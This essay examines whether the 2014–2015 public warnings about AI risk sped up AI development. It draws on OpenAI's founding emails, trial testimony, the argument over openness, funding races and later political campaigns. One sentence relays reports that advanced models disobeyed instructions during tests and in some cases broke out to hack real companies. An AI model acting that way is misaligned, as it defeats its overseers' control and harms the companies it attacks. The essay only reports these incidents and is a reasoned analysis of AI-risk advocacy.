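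Google and DeepMind come up throughout the later correspondence. In November Musk suggested the name "Freemind" as a contrast to what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". When the others planned to announce $100 million in funding, he told them to say $1 billion, because the smaller figure would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors didn't provide.

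Altman's testimony in May 2026 agrees with the emails on this point. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead. He also said that the founders "didn't think AGI should be under the control of one person" (*Elon Musk made 'hair-raising' demands for control of OpenAI, Sam Altman testifies*, The Irish Times, 2026). In court he used this principle against Musk, who had later demanded control of OpenAI. But two of the other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, had told Musk in September 2017, years before the trial, that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship".

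The founders worried mainly about who would control a superhuman machine, while Bostrom's deeper worry was that nobody could control it. But they had not misread him, because he had also warned in his book about the lead that the first project might gain. Stuart Russell told the Oakland court much the same about AGI, according to ABC News. That warning can make a person who distrusts the leading company want to overtake it, and the 2015 emails are a clear example.

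### The argument over openness

OpenAI's founders planned to publish their research so that no small group would control AI. In the interview that accompanied the launch, Altman said that many AIs would work to stop the occasional bad actor, much as the many decent people restrain the few villains. He thought a single AI far more powerful than anything else would be much more dangerous, especially if someone like Dr. Evil got hold of it.

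In *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay of 17 December 2015, Scott Alexander complained that people were discussing who would "use" a superhuman intelligence as if it were a microwave. He would count it as good news if a villain could make one obey, because somebody would then have learned to control it. In his view, more copies would not help if nobody could control any of them.

The founders read this criticism within weeks. On 2 January 2016 a correspondent, whose name the court papers conceal, sent Musk the essay and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger to the world. Musk forwarded it to his colleagues. In a reply to which Musk answered "Yup", Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and "it's totally OK to not share the science".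 He added that sharing everything was meanwhile the right strategy "for recruitment purposes".

OpenAI did not entirely hide this position. In March 2016 Brockman proposed telling a *Wired* fact-checker that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. But readers of the launch interview would have had little idea that openness was partly a way to recruit people, or that the founders might give it up.

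In a 2017 paper on the strategic implications of openness, Bostrom wrote that more openness would do mostly good in the short term, and that sharing safety techniques would probably help in the long term too. He was less sure about sharing source code and scientific results. If everyone can copy the leader's work, rivals will be close together when advanced AI arrives. A developer with a two-year lead can spend six months on testing, but one with a three-week lead may lose the race if it adopts any precaution that takes time or makes its system less capable. The same concern applies to harmless early research if it helps the followers keep up.

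In July 2017 Sutskever reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to train simulated figures to run over obstacles. Six months later Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, warned Musk that a lab that couldn't compete with Google but published everything might be "making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a much larger scale. By September 2020 Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and Musk complained publicly that this seemed like the opposite of open.

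Alexander's fear of a recipe in every household therefore did not come true through OpenAI's most powerful models. But the company's retreat from openness created a different problem for his side of the argument, because the founders had justified another AGI laboratory by saying that it would belong to everyone, and by 2020 it looked much more like a second DeepMind.

### A crowded field before OpenAI

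Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI, four years before the headlines. Google bought it in January 2014. Technology companies were hiring researchers for commercial reasons, because deep learning had started to work, and that competition would have started without a warning from Hawking. *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers* (pbokelly, 2015) reproduces Steven Levy's introduction to the launch interview, which describes Google, Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and even Toyota as "scrambling to hire researchers".

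OpenAI immediately drove up pay for AI researchers. On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone on the team. The next day OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary from the $175,000 it had first offered to $275,000. In February 2016 Brockman listed what competitors were paying, including about $800,000 a year to one researcher at Facebook and $765,000, mostly in stock, to another at Google. Musk told him to offer more, because he thought DeepMind would beat OpenAI unless it hired the best people anywhere.

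These figures support both sides. OpenAI was a determined new bidder for researchers, but its competitors were already paying several times as much. Some researchers joined OpenAI for less than they could have earned elsewhere, so they came partly for its mission.

For several years OpenAI was too small to worry Google. By Sutskever's count in July 2017, it had 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks. He wanted 5,000, and estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two main AI groups, had about 100,000. Musk wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was on a path to "certain failure relative to Google", and in December that it had no chance of being relevant without a dramatic change. If OpenAI had closed then, few people would now accuse it of starting a race.

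### How the rivalry grew

OpenAI's response to its shortage of money did much more to intensify competition than its launch had. In June 2017, Sutskever explained that researchers could now combine hundreds of processors in one experiment, so the smallest useful cluster had become 10 to 100 times bigger. A charity could not pay for a cluster that size. By its own account in Fortune (2024), OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else as a non-profit. The total was far below the promised $1 billion.

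The fear of DeepMind that had led OpenAI's founders to start it as a charity in 2015 later led them to sell products. Musk wrote in December 2018 that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary and partnered with Microsoft. Altman defended the arrangement to Musk in October 2020 by saying that OpenAI couldn't "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars".

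OpenAI also gave rise to other competitors. Amodei left to lead Anthropic, and Musk, who had resigned from the board in 2018, started xAI in 2023. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) opens by claiming that without the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly. This is a journalist's judgement with no estimate of the delay, but it is easy to believe, because by then two of Google's main competitors were OpenAI and a company that former OpenAI staff had founded.

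By October 2022 Altman was also thinking about how to keep others out. Willison quotes an email in which Altman told the board it was an advantage that others would be less likely to release equally powerful models and that new projects would struggle to raise money. OpenAI launched ChatGPT the next month. Altman's prediction may have been right about a few small companies, but it was badly wrong about the industry as a whole.

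Even this was not an inevitable result of the 2015 decision. Willison recalls a Forbes report that OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT. Later events in the chain from Musk's tweet depended on a growing number of decisions by other people, many of them made for commercial reasons that had nothing to do with Bostrom.

OpenAI also employed people who worked on safety, including Schulman and Paul Christiano. Christiano, who had won one of the 2015 grants, later led safety research there. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training a system on people's judgements of its behaviour, so OpenAI's launch had not ended all cooperation between the supposed rivals. But the method also made AI systems better at doing what people asked, and therefore much easier to sell. It later helped OpenAI turn its language models into ChatGPT.

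### Whether quiet persuasion would have done the same

Quiet work might not have prevented any of this. Musk's quarrel with Page, Altman's proposal, and his conversations with Muehlhauser and Karnofsky were all private. Peter Thiel, who had supported MIRI for years, was among the donors named at OpenAI's launch. Open Philanthropy, whose head thought publicity was hazardous, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

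DeepMind is an even better example, because its founders had formed their views on superhuman AI while the subject was still obscure. In February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had interested him and many others in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was needling a harsh critic, so the tweet deserves some scepticism. But if he meant it, years of writing for a small audience had caused much of the acceleration that people now blame on the headlines. A few rich and ambitious readers were enough to start an AI laboratory, and advocates of elite outreach wanted to persuade a few influential people.

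The publicity probably mattered more for hiring than for the decision to start a laboratory. Altman and Musk could have made that decision in any year, but they also needed excellent researchers to accept less money for the sake of a mission. In 2013 many of those researchers might have found a laboratory for safe AGI embarrassing. By the end of 2015, leaders of their field had signed an open letter about making AI beneficial, and newspapers had been discussing the danger for over a year. Musk wanted a version of the launch announcement for general readers because it would help to have "the public root for us to succeed". No recruit says in an email that the headlines or the letter persuaded him to join, so the effect on hiring is an inference.

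Musk was harder to replace than the publicity. In February 2023, Altman texted him, "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Altman may have exaggerated, since he was thanking a man whose public attacks hurt him. But even if Altman was right, Musk might well have funded a rival to Google had he kept his fears private, because he already knew DeepMind and had quarrelled with Page.

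### How much acceleration would outweigh the gains

The documents show that Altman had read and admired Bostrom's book, that he and Musk wanted a rival to Google, and that OpenAI competed hard for researchers and money. The case against the publicity depends on two inferences, that the founders would not have acted without it and that OpenAI made advanced AI arrive much sooner.

Suppose the publicity brought serious safety research forward by *g* years and dangerous AI forward by *a* years. Researchers then gain *g* − *a* years to prepare, so the publicity did harm on balance if *a* is larger than *g*. If *p* is the probability that OpenAI would not have existed without the publicity, and *d* is the number of years by which OpenAI brought dangerous AI closer, the expected value of *a* is *p* × *d*.

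Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose the publicity gave safety research a head start of only one year, since Open Philanthropy was already investigating the subject. If there was a one in four chance that OpenAI depended on the publicity, OpenAI would need to have brought dangerous AI forward by four years to cancel the expected gain. If OpenAI certainly depended on it, one year would be enough.

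This treats every year of research as equally valuable, although the field is far larger now than in 2015. By Farquhar's estimates, AI risk organisations spent about $22 million from 2014 to 2017, roughly $15 million more than if spending had stayed at its 2014 level. Two funders alone may have directed about $94 million to AI safety in 2025. At that rate, two months of research funding now equals all the extra spending of those early years. Given the same one-in-four chance, the publicity would have done net harm even if OpenAI had brought dangerous AI forward by only eight months.

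The two results differ so much because they are based on different estimates of what early research was worth. Early funding paid to train people who could then work on the problem for a decade, and whom later donors could fund, which makes the longer figure more reasonable. But researchers today can study systems much closer to the ones they fear, so a month lost now may be worth more than a month in 2015.

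Neither calculation includes the harm that Bostrom described in his paper on openness. More competitors could leave each one less time for precautions, even if OpenAI hardly changed when advanced AI arrives. But if OpenAI brought ChatGPT forward by a year, it may not have brought dangerous AI forward by as much. Governments had ignored Musk's warnings for years, and an earlier ChatGPT gave them an earlier reason to pay attention.

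## How much one episode can prove

Whether the publicity did more harm than good depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Medical researchers face the same problem when they can't run a trial, so they sometimes look for a natural experiment, an event that nobody arranged as a test but that sharply changed one condition for some people and not for others.

The textbook case is John Snow's study of cholera in London in 1854. Two companies piped water to the same streets, often to neighbouring houses. Two years earlier, one of them had moved its intake upriver, away from the city's sewage. Snow found that deaths were more than eight times as frequent in houses that still got the dirty water. Both companies served rich and poor families, and few families had chosen their supplier for its water, so it was hard to think of another explanation.

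Snow knew when the water had changed, he could compare similar neighbours, and nothing else had changed for just one of the groups. The publicity of 2014 and 2015 only partly meets the first condition and barely meets the other two.

### Why 2015 is a poor natural experiment

Attention to AI risk rose steeply in 2014, but press coverage of AI had already been climbing since 2009. Professors, investors and officials heard a great deal about superintelligence, while few American voters had heard much about AI at all by the spring of 2015. Voters can't have split along party lines over a message that most of them had missed, so the lack of a partisan fight over AI in 2016 is only weak evidence that public warnings don't cause one.

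The episode has no comparison group like Snow's neighbours. AI researchers in most countries read the same papers and much of the same English-language news, so few of them can have reached the end of 2015 without hearing that Musk had compared AI to summoning a demon. Engineered viruses are a poor comparison, even though some of the same institutes worried about them, because virologists were having their own public dispute over experiments that made flu viruses spread more easily. The American government suspended funding for some of that work in October 2014.

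A bigger difficulty is that AI itself was changing. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students, one of them Ilya Sutskever, won the main image-recognition contest with a neural network that got about 15 percent of the answers wrong, compared with about 26 percent for the next best entry. Deep learning's success after that can explain much of what people credit to the publicity or blame on it. It gave Google a reason to buy DeepMind, students a reason to enter the field and journalists a reason to write about it. It probably helped cause the warnings too, since Musk had invested in two AI companies before he tweeted about Bostrom's book. Because of this shared cause, which statisticians call a confounder, warnings and investment could have risen together even if neither affected the other.

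AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016. Much of the evidence about the publicity dates from after that match, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", AI Impacts' first survey of researchers and the White House report. AlphaGo can't explain the evidence from the two years before the match, which consists of the San Juan conference, the January letter, the grant applications, the sceptics' replies and the launch of OpenAI.

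Two years is too short to test the fears that going public would damage credibility and make AI risk a partisan issue. But over a longer period, AlphaGo, large language models and ChatGPT could explain almost any change.

The accounts are also unrepresentative, because most come from people who stayed in the field and did well in it. A student who heard Musk in 2014, decided that AI risk was for cranks and went into robotics has little reason to write about it.

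### An illustration in numbers

Even a poor experiment can justify some change of mind, and we can use Bayes' rule to work out how much. To apply it, we compare how likely an observation would be if a belief were true with how likely it would be if the belief were false. The figures here are invented to show the method.

Take the fear that publicity makes AI researchers close ranks, and suppose that someone thinks it equally likely to be sound or unsound. If the fear were sound, the chance of seeing little hostility in 2015 might be 0.3. If it were unsound, the chance might be 0.8, because a few researchers could be hostile for other reasons. After seeing little hostility, the person should put the probability that the fear is sound at

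(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.15 / 0.55, or about 27 percent.

A fall from 50 to 27 percent is a large change for one episode. It is justified only if the researchers were typical, and the organisers of the San Juan conference had picked their guests. Suppose there was a probability *s* that the guest list alone guaranteed a friendly meeting, whatever publicity does to researchers in general. The chance of a friendly meeting is then *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.3 if the fear is sound, and *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.8 if it is not. If *s* is 0.6, these chances are 0.72 and 0.92. They differ by 0.2 instead of 0.5, and the person's estimate falls only to 44 percent.

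| Belief beforehand that the fear is sound | After a typical group shows little hostility | After a largely hand-picked group shows little hostility |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 16% |
| 50% | 27% | 44% |
| 80% | 60% | 76% |

Two people can agree about everything that happened in San Juan and still disagree about whether publicity is dangerous. Someone who was 80 percent sure of the danger in 2013 could accept the friendly meeting as evidence against it and still reasonably believe in it.

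A hostile meeting would have been much more informative, because the guest list could explain a friendly meeting but not a hostile one. If hand-picked guests had attacked the whole idea, a 50 percent prior should have risen to 78 percent, the same as for a typical group. Nate Soares had expected an argument even from these guests, which is a reason to set *s* below 0.6.

The example also leaves out polite indifference, which may best describe how most researchers reacted. And it concerns only one fear. The warnings could still have encouraged a race despite the friendly reception in San Juan, which may even have helped OpenAI recruit.

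### The alarm of 2023

Later campaigns provide more observations, but under different conditions. On 29 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter very unlike the one it had released after the 2015 San Juan conference. The institute now warned of an "out-of-control race" between AI laboratories and called for an immediate pause in the most advanced research, and thousands of people signed. Brustein (2023), in *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, compared the two letters and found no warning in the 2015 documents that self-interested technology companies might come to dominate the field.

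Anthony Aguirre, who attended the San Juan conference and helped draft the 2023 letter, told Brustein that the first meeting had been positive and collegial. "What there wasn't then was giant companies competing with one another," he said. Google, Facebook and others were already bidding against each other for researchers in 2015, so Aguirre presumably meant competition to release products. Still, asking companies to pause is much more hostile than asking for research, and the response to the 2015 letter could not have shown how they would react to a request to pause.

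The leading companies did not pause, as the 2023 letter had asked them to. Musk signed the letter and started xAI the same year, so for the second time he warned publicly about AI and then backed a new laboratory. This somewhat supports the fear that warnings feed a race, though by 2023 he had fallen out with OpenAI and had commercial reasons to compete with it.

The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists in signing the extinction statement of May 2023, which was far blunter than the 2015 letter. So many senior researchers signed it that it is hard to describe the profession as united against the warning. But ChatGPT had come out six months earlier, and what researchers had seen it do could have alarmed them even if publicity usually makes them defensive. In the invented example, if the chance of such a reception was 0.7 when the fear was sound and 0.9 when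 it was not, the estimate would fall only from 27 percent to 23.

The 2015 and 2023 results also aren't independent. The same institute ran the San Juan conference and published the pause letter, and Musk, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were prominent both times. If they happened to be unusually good or bad messengers, that could have skewed both results in the same direction.

Some people who wanted more attention for AI risk were uneasy about getting it so quickly. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's first executive director, wrote in 2023 that the campaign "may have been too successful too soon". He thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away. If so, by 2028 people would have seen AI's benefits and its everyday harms but no catastrophe. They might then remember 2023 as they remember *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report on how natural limits could constrain economic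 growth. Politicians who had risked their reputations would be embarrassed, and they would be hardest to persuade just as the danger became acute.

This is the old fear of raising an alarm too early, now with a specific date. Ó hÉigeartaigh didn't call the campaign a mistake, because starting that early might prove necessary. He wanted campaigners to admit that nobody knew when dangerous systems would arrive, and to avoid antagonising researchers who studied present harms, because those researchers might look right in five years. One reader replied that AI would be so impressive by 2033 that few people would feel deceived, which Ó hÉigeartaigh called a strong counter-argument. Another reader thought that useful products and no disaster would instead make the worriers look foolish.

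Events since then have not settled the argument. Ó hÉigeartaigh was describing a world in which progress is slow, but it has been fast. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions reports of advanced models disobeying instructions during tests and in some cases breaking out to hack real companies.

A comparison like his has appeared anyway. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is by two people who have spent much of their careers criticising apocalyptic claims about the environment. They are sceptical of people who put a probability on AI catastrophe, and they doubt that AI agents act of their own volition. But they also think such software can do terrible damage without being autonomous and that governments have to deal with it, so an exaggerated alarm has not led them to dismiss every danger.

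### MIRI returns to the public

MIRI cut its outreach in 2013 to concentrate on mathematics. In December 2020 Soares wrote that a research effort MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its main work, to get governments to agree to stop the development of AI smarter than people.

MIRI said that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and that the public and officials had also been more receptive than expected. Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on training large new models, was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened a Senate forum by asking each guest for the probability of doom.

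MIRI's change of course is poor evidence that it should have campaigned in 2013. Cutting outreach then and resuming it in 2023 could both have been right, because ChatGPT had made people curious in the meantime. But MIRI's surprise does count against the old case for quiet work. Its staff knew the arguments for pessimism about the public as well as anyone, yet they found ordinary people's reactions more sensible than they had predicted.

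One MIRI staff member recorded a dissent from the change, arguing that MIRI would do more good by influencing decision-makers at AI companies and building agreement among scientists. This repeated the case for elite outreach from ten years earlier.

In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) wrote, "We do not want to shift the Overton window, we want to shatter it." Several people had advised its staff to be more diplomatic and not to waste credibility by sounding odd. MIRI replied that many other organisations were already taking that approach, and claimed that many people there agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. It accepted that it might receive fewer invitations for being blunt. It also asked people who had known about the danger for years, but had kept quiet or talked only to other insiders, to start discussing it with friends and family.

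This strategy tests the fear of ridicule most directly. People who disagreed with MIRI argued with it in detail rather than avoiding the subject, as in any ordinary intellectual dispute. One reader complained that MIRI wanted to shut down a whole field based on informal arguments, and had made no successful predictions that would help others check those arguments.

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and it became a *New York Times* bestseller. Bengio, the former central banker Ben Bernanke, and people as far apart politically as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon endorsed it, which is weak evidence that the subject was neither widely ridiculed nor partisan. Bostrom had written for scholars when few people were discussing the subject, whereas the 2025 book was for general readers, had a planned publicity campaign, and came out when AI was in the news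 every day.

Late that year MIRI told potential donors that members of Congress had found the book valuable, though it was too early to be confident of its effects. MIRI had reason to be optimistic because it was trying to raise $6 million, and it was in a weak position to know the book's effects because it wanted to hire somebody to measure which messages worked. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book in *Asterisk* magazine, did not find its argument more convincing for being famous. She complained that it had hardly changed since 2008, although the technology had.

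### AI risk as an election issue

In 2026 mainstream politicians took up AI risk. In April Senator Bernie Sanders brought American and Chinese researchers together to call for cooperation on safety. In May President Trump said he had talked to China's leader, Xi Jinping, about guardrails, and more than 60 of Trump's allies signed a letter asking the government to vet new models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* attributes the change in Washington to recent advances in AI, and cites a report that the government changed its mind because Anthropic's model Mythos could speed up complex cyberattacks. This explanation is more believable from the Center for AI Safety than from a rival, because the Center organised the 2023 extinction statement and would gain from crediting its own publicity.

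Both sides funded campaigns in the congressional elections that November. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Public First, a group that supports stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 candidates it backed won. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million. Of its 48 candidates, 41 won, but many of them were in safe seats. Public First's funders include Dario Amodei, who had helped choose the 2015 grants. Greg Brockman of OpenAI gave $25 million to Leading the Future, then withdrew a second gift of the same size after his employees protested.

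Political spending by the AI industry is another confounder. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported in June that industry-backed groups had made AI a more visible issue for voters by raising hundreds of millions of dollars to influence the debate. Nothing comparable existed in 2015, when Musk's $10 million gift was the largest sum in the field.

Voters were also angry about several things. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, emphasises opposition to data centres, the huge buildings full of computers that AI companies need. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* found that voters restricted or rejected data centres in 44 of the 45 local and state ballots with complete counts. Campaigners in those ballots mostly talked about noise, electricity bills and the environment. It is much less clear how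 many people voted out of fear of losing control of AI.

Few voters seem to have given that danger priority. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June. Twenty-seven percent thought AI would likely make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. By late September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 percent at least somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival. People will more readily say they are concerned than call extinction likely, so these results don't show that opinion changed over the summer.

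The polls give some support to the fear that AI risk would become partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity. In 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 percent. A national poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* found that 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

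If the division is real, it is recent. Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI in data from October 2025, though its measure combined worries about many different subjects. Liberals and conservatives were about equally worried nine years after Musk's first warning, so the publicity of 2014 is an unlikely cause. Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", is a more obvious cause. The division also doesn't look like a conservative backlash, because conservatives were no less worried in 2026 than in 2023.

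The messengers may have become a problem, however. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) tested the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Respondents supported the six proposed safety policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. A famous businessman's alarm was a novelty in 2014, but by 2026 all three men ran AI companies and Musk had spent more than $445 million on the elections.

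The clearest backlash so far has been about money. After a resignation drew wide attention in September 2026, many social media users accused people who warned about AI of running a paid campaign to spread left-wing politics or to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders were promoting this story for their own purposes. He campaigns on the other side of the argument but concedes that well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings. Advocates of quiet work had expected the public to find the warnings silly or premature, and had said little about the possibility that people would suspect the warnings were paid for. That accusation would have been hard to make in 2015, when the whole field spent a few million dollars.

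Worry about superintelligence and present harms also went together more easily than critics in 2016 had expected. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won easily, expressed both in his victory speech: "Tech titans build bunkers while warning the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction." TVW still reports the objection that talk of doom distracts people from immediate problems, however.

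### Evidence that would settle more of it

Private correspondence would help most with questions of motive. In the trial over OpenAI, lawyers produced a January 2018 email in which Brockman told his co-founders that their "fiduciary duty should be to humanity". According to the Center for AI Safety, he asked in his diary a few weeks later, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Anyone who read only the email would have misjudged him, and reading only the diary might have been misleading too.

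Similar records must exist for other parts of the episode, and the replies to the San Juan invitations would be especially useful. The publicity deserves part of the credit for the meeting if professors wrote in late 2014 that they were coming because the newspapers had made the subject impossible to ignore, but much less if they came because Russell had asked them. Letters from people who declined would show whether the headlines had put anyone off. Messages between OpenAI and the researchers it was recruiting in 2015 could show whether the public warnings had helped attract them.

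Researchers' own explanations are worth more if they wrote them at the time. Yudkowsky wrote his account of San Juan in 2023 and David Krueger wrote his memoir in 2026, when both knew how the story had turned out. Doctoral applications from 2012 to 2017 would be better evidence, because applicants have to explain what they want to study and why, and universities record the date. Hinton and Bengio signed both the mild 2015 letter and the 2023 extinction statement. Their notes or emails from the years between could show when each began to worry and what he had just read or seen.

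The Future of Life Institute's records could provide a small natural experiment. Nearly 300 teams applied for grants in 2015, and some must have narrowly missed out. If the winners and the teams just below them went on to do similar amounts of safety research, the money made little difference. This would test the effect of Musk's gift, not of his warnings, but people often credit the publicity with the effects of both.

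Separating the effect of the warnings from that of progress in deep learning would require comparing places or specialities that got different amounts of each. Newspapers in some languages must have covered Musk and Hawking less than the British and American press did. If the publicity mattered, researchers in countries with heavy coverage should have turned to safety sooner than equally strong deep learning groups elsewhere. If they all turned at about the same time, the technology is the better explanation. The comparison would have to use early data, because ideas have since spread between countries. For example, the Center for AI Safety mentions research that found an engaged audience in China for Western writing on AI safety.

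Such a comparison cannot show whether OpenAI would have been founded without the publicity, because the decision to found it was made once, by a handful of people. Their letters and diaries are probably the best evidence anyone will have.
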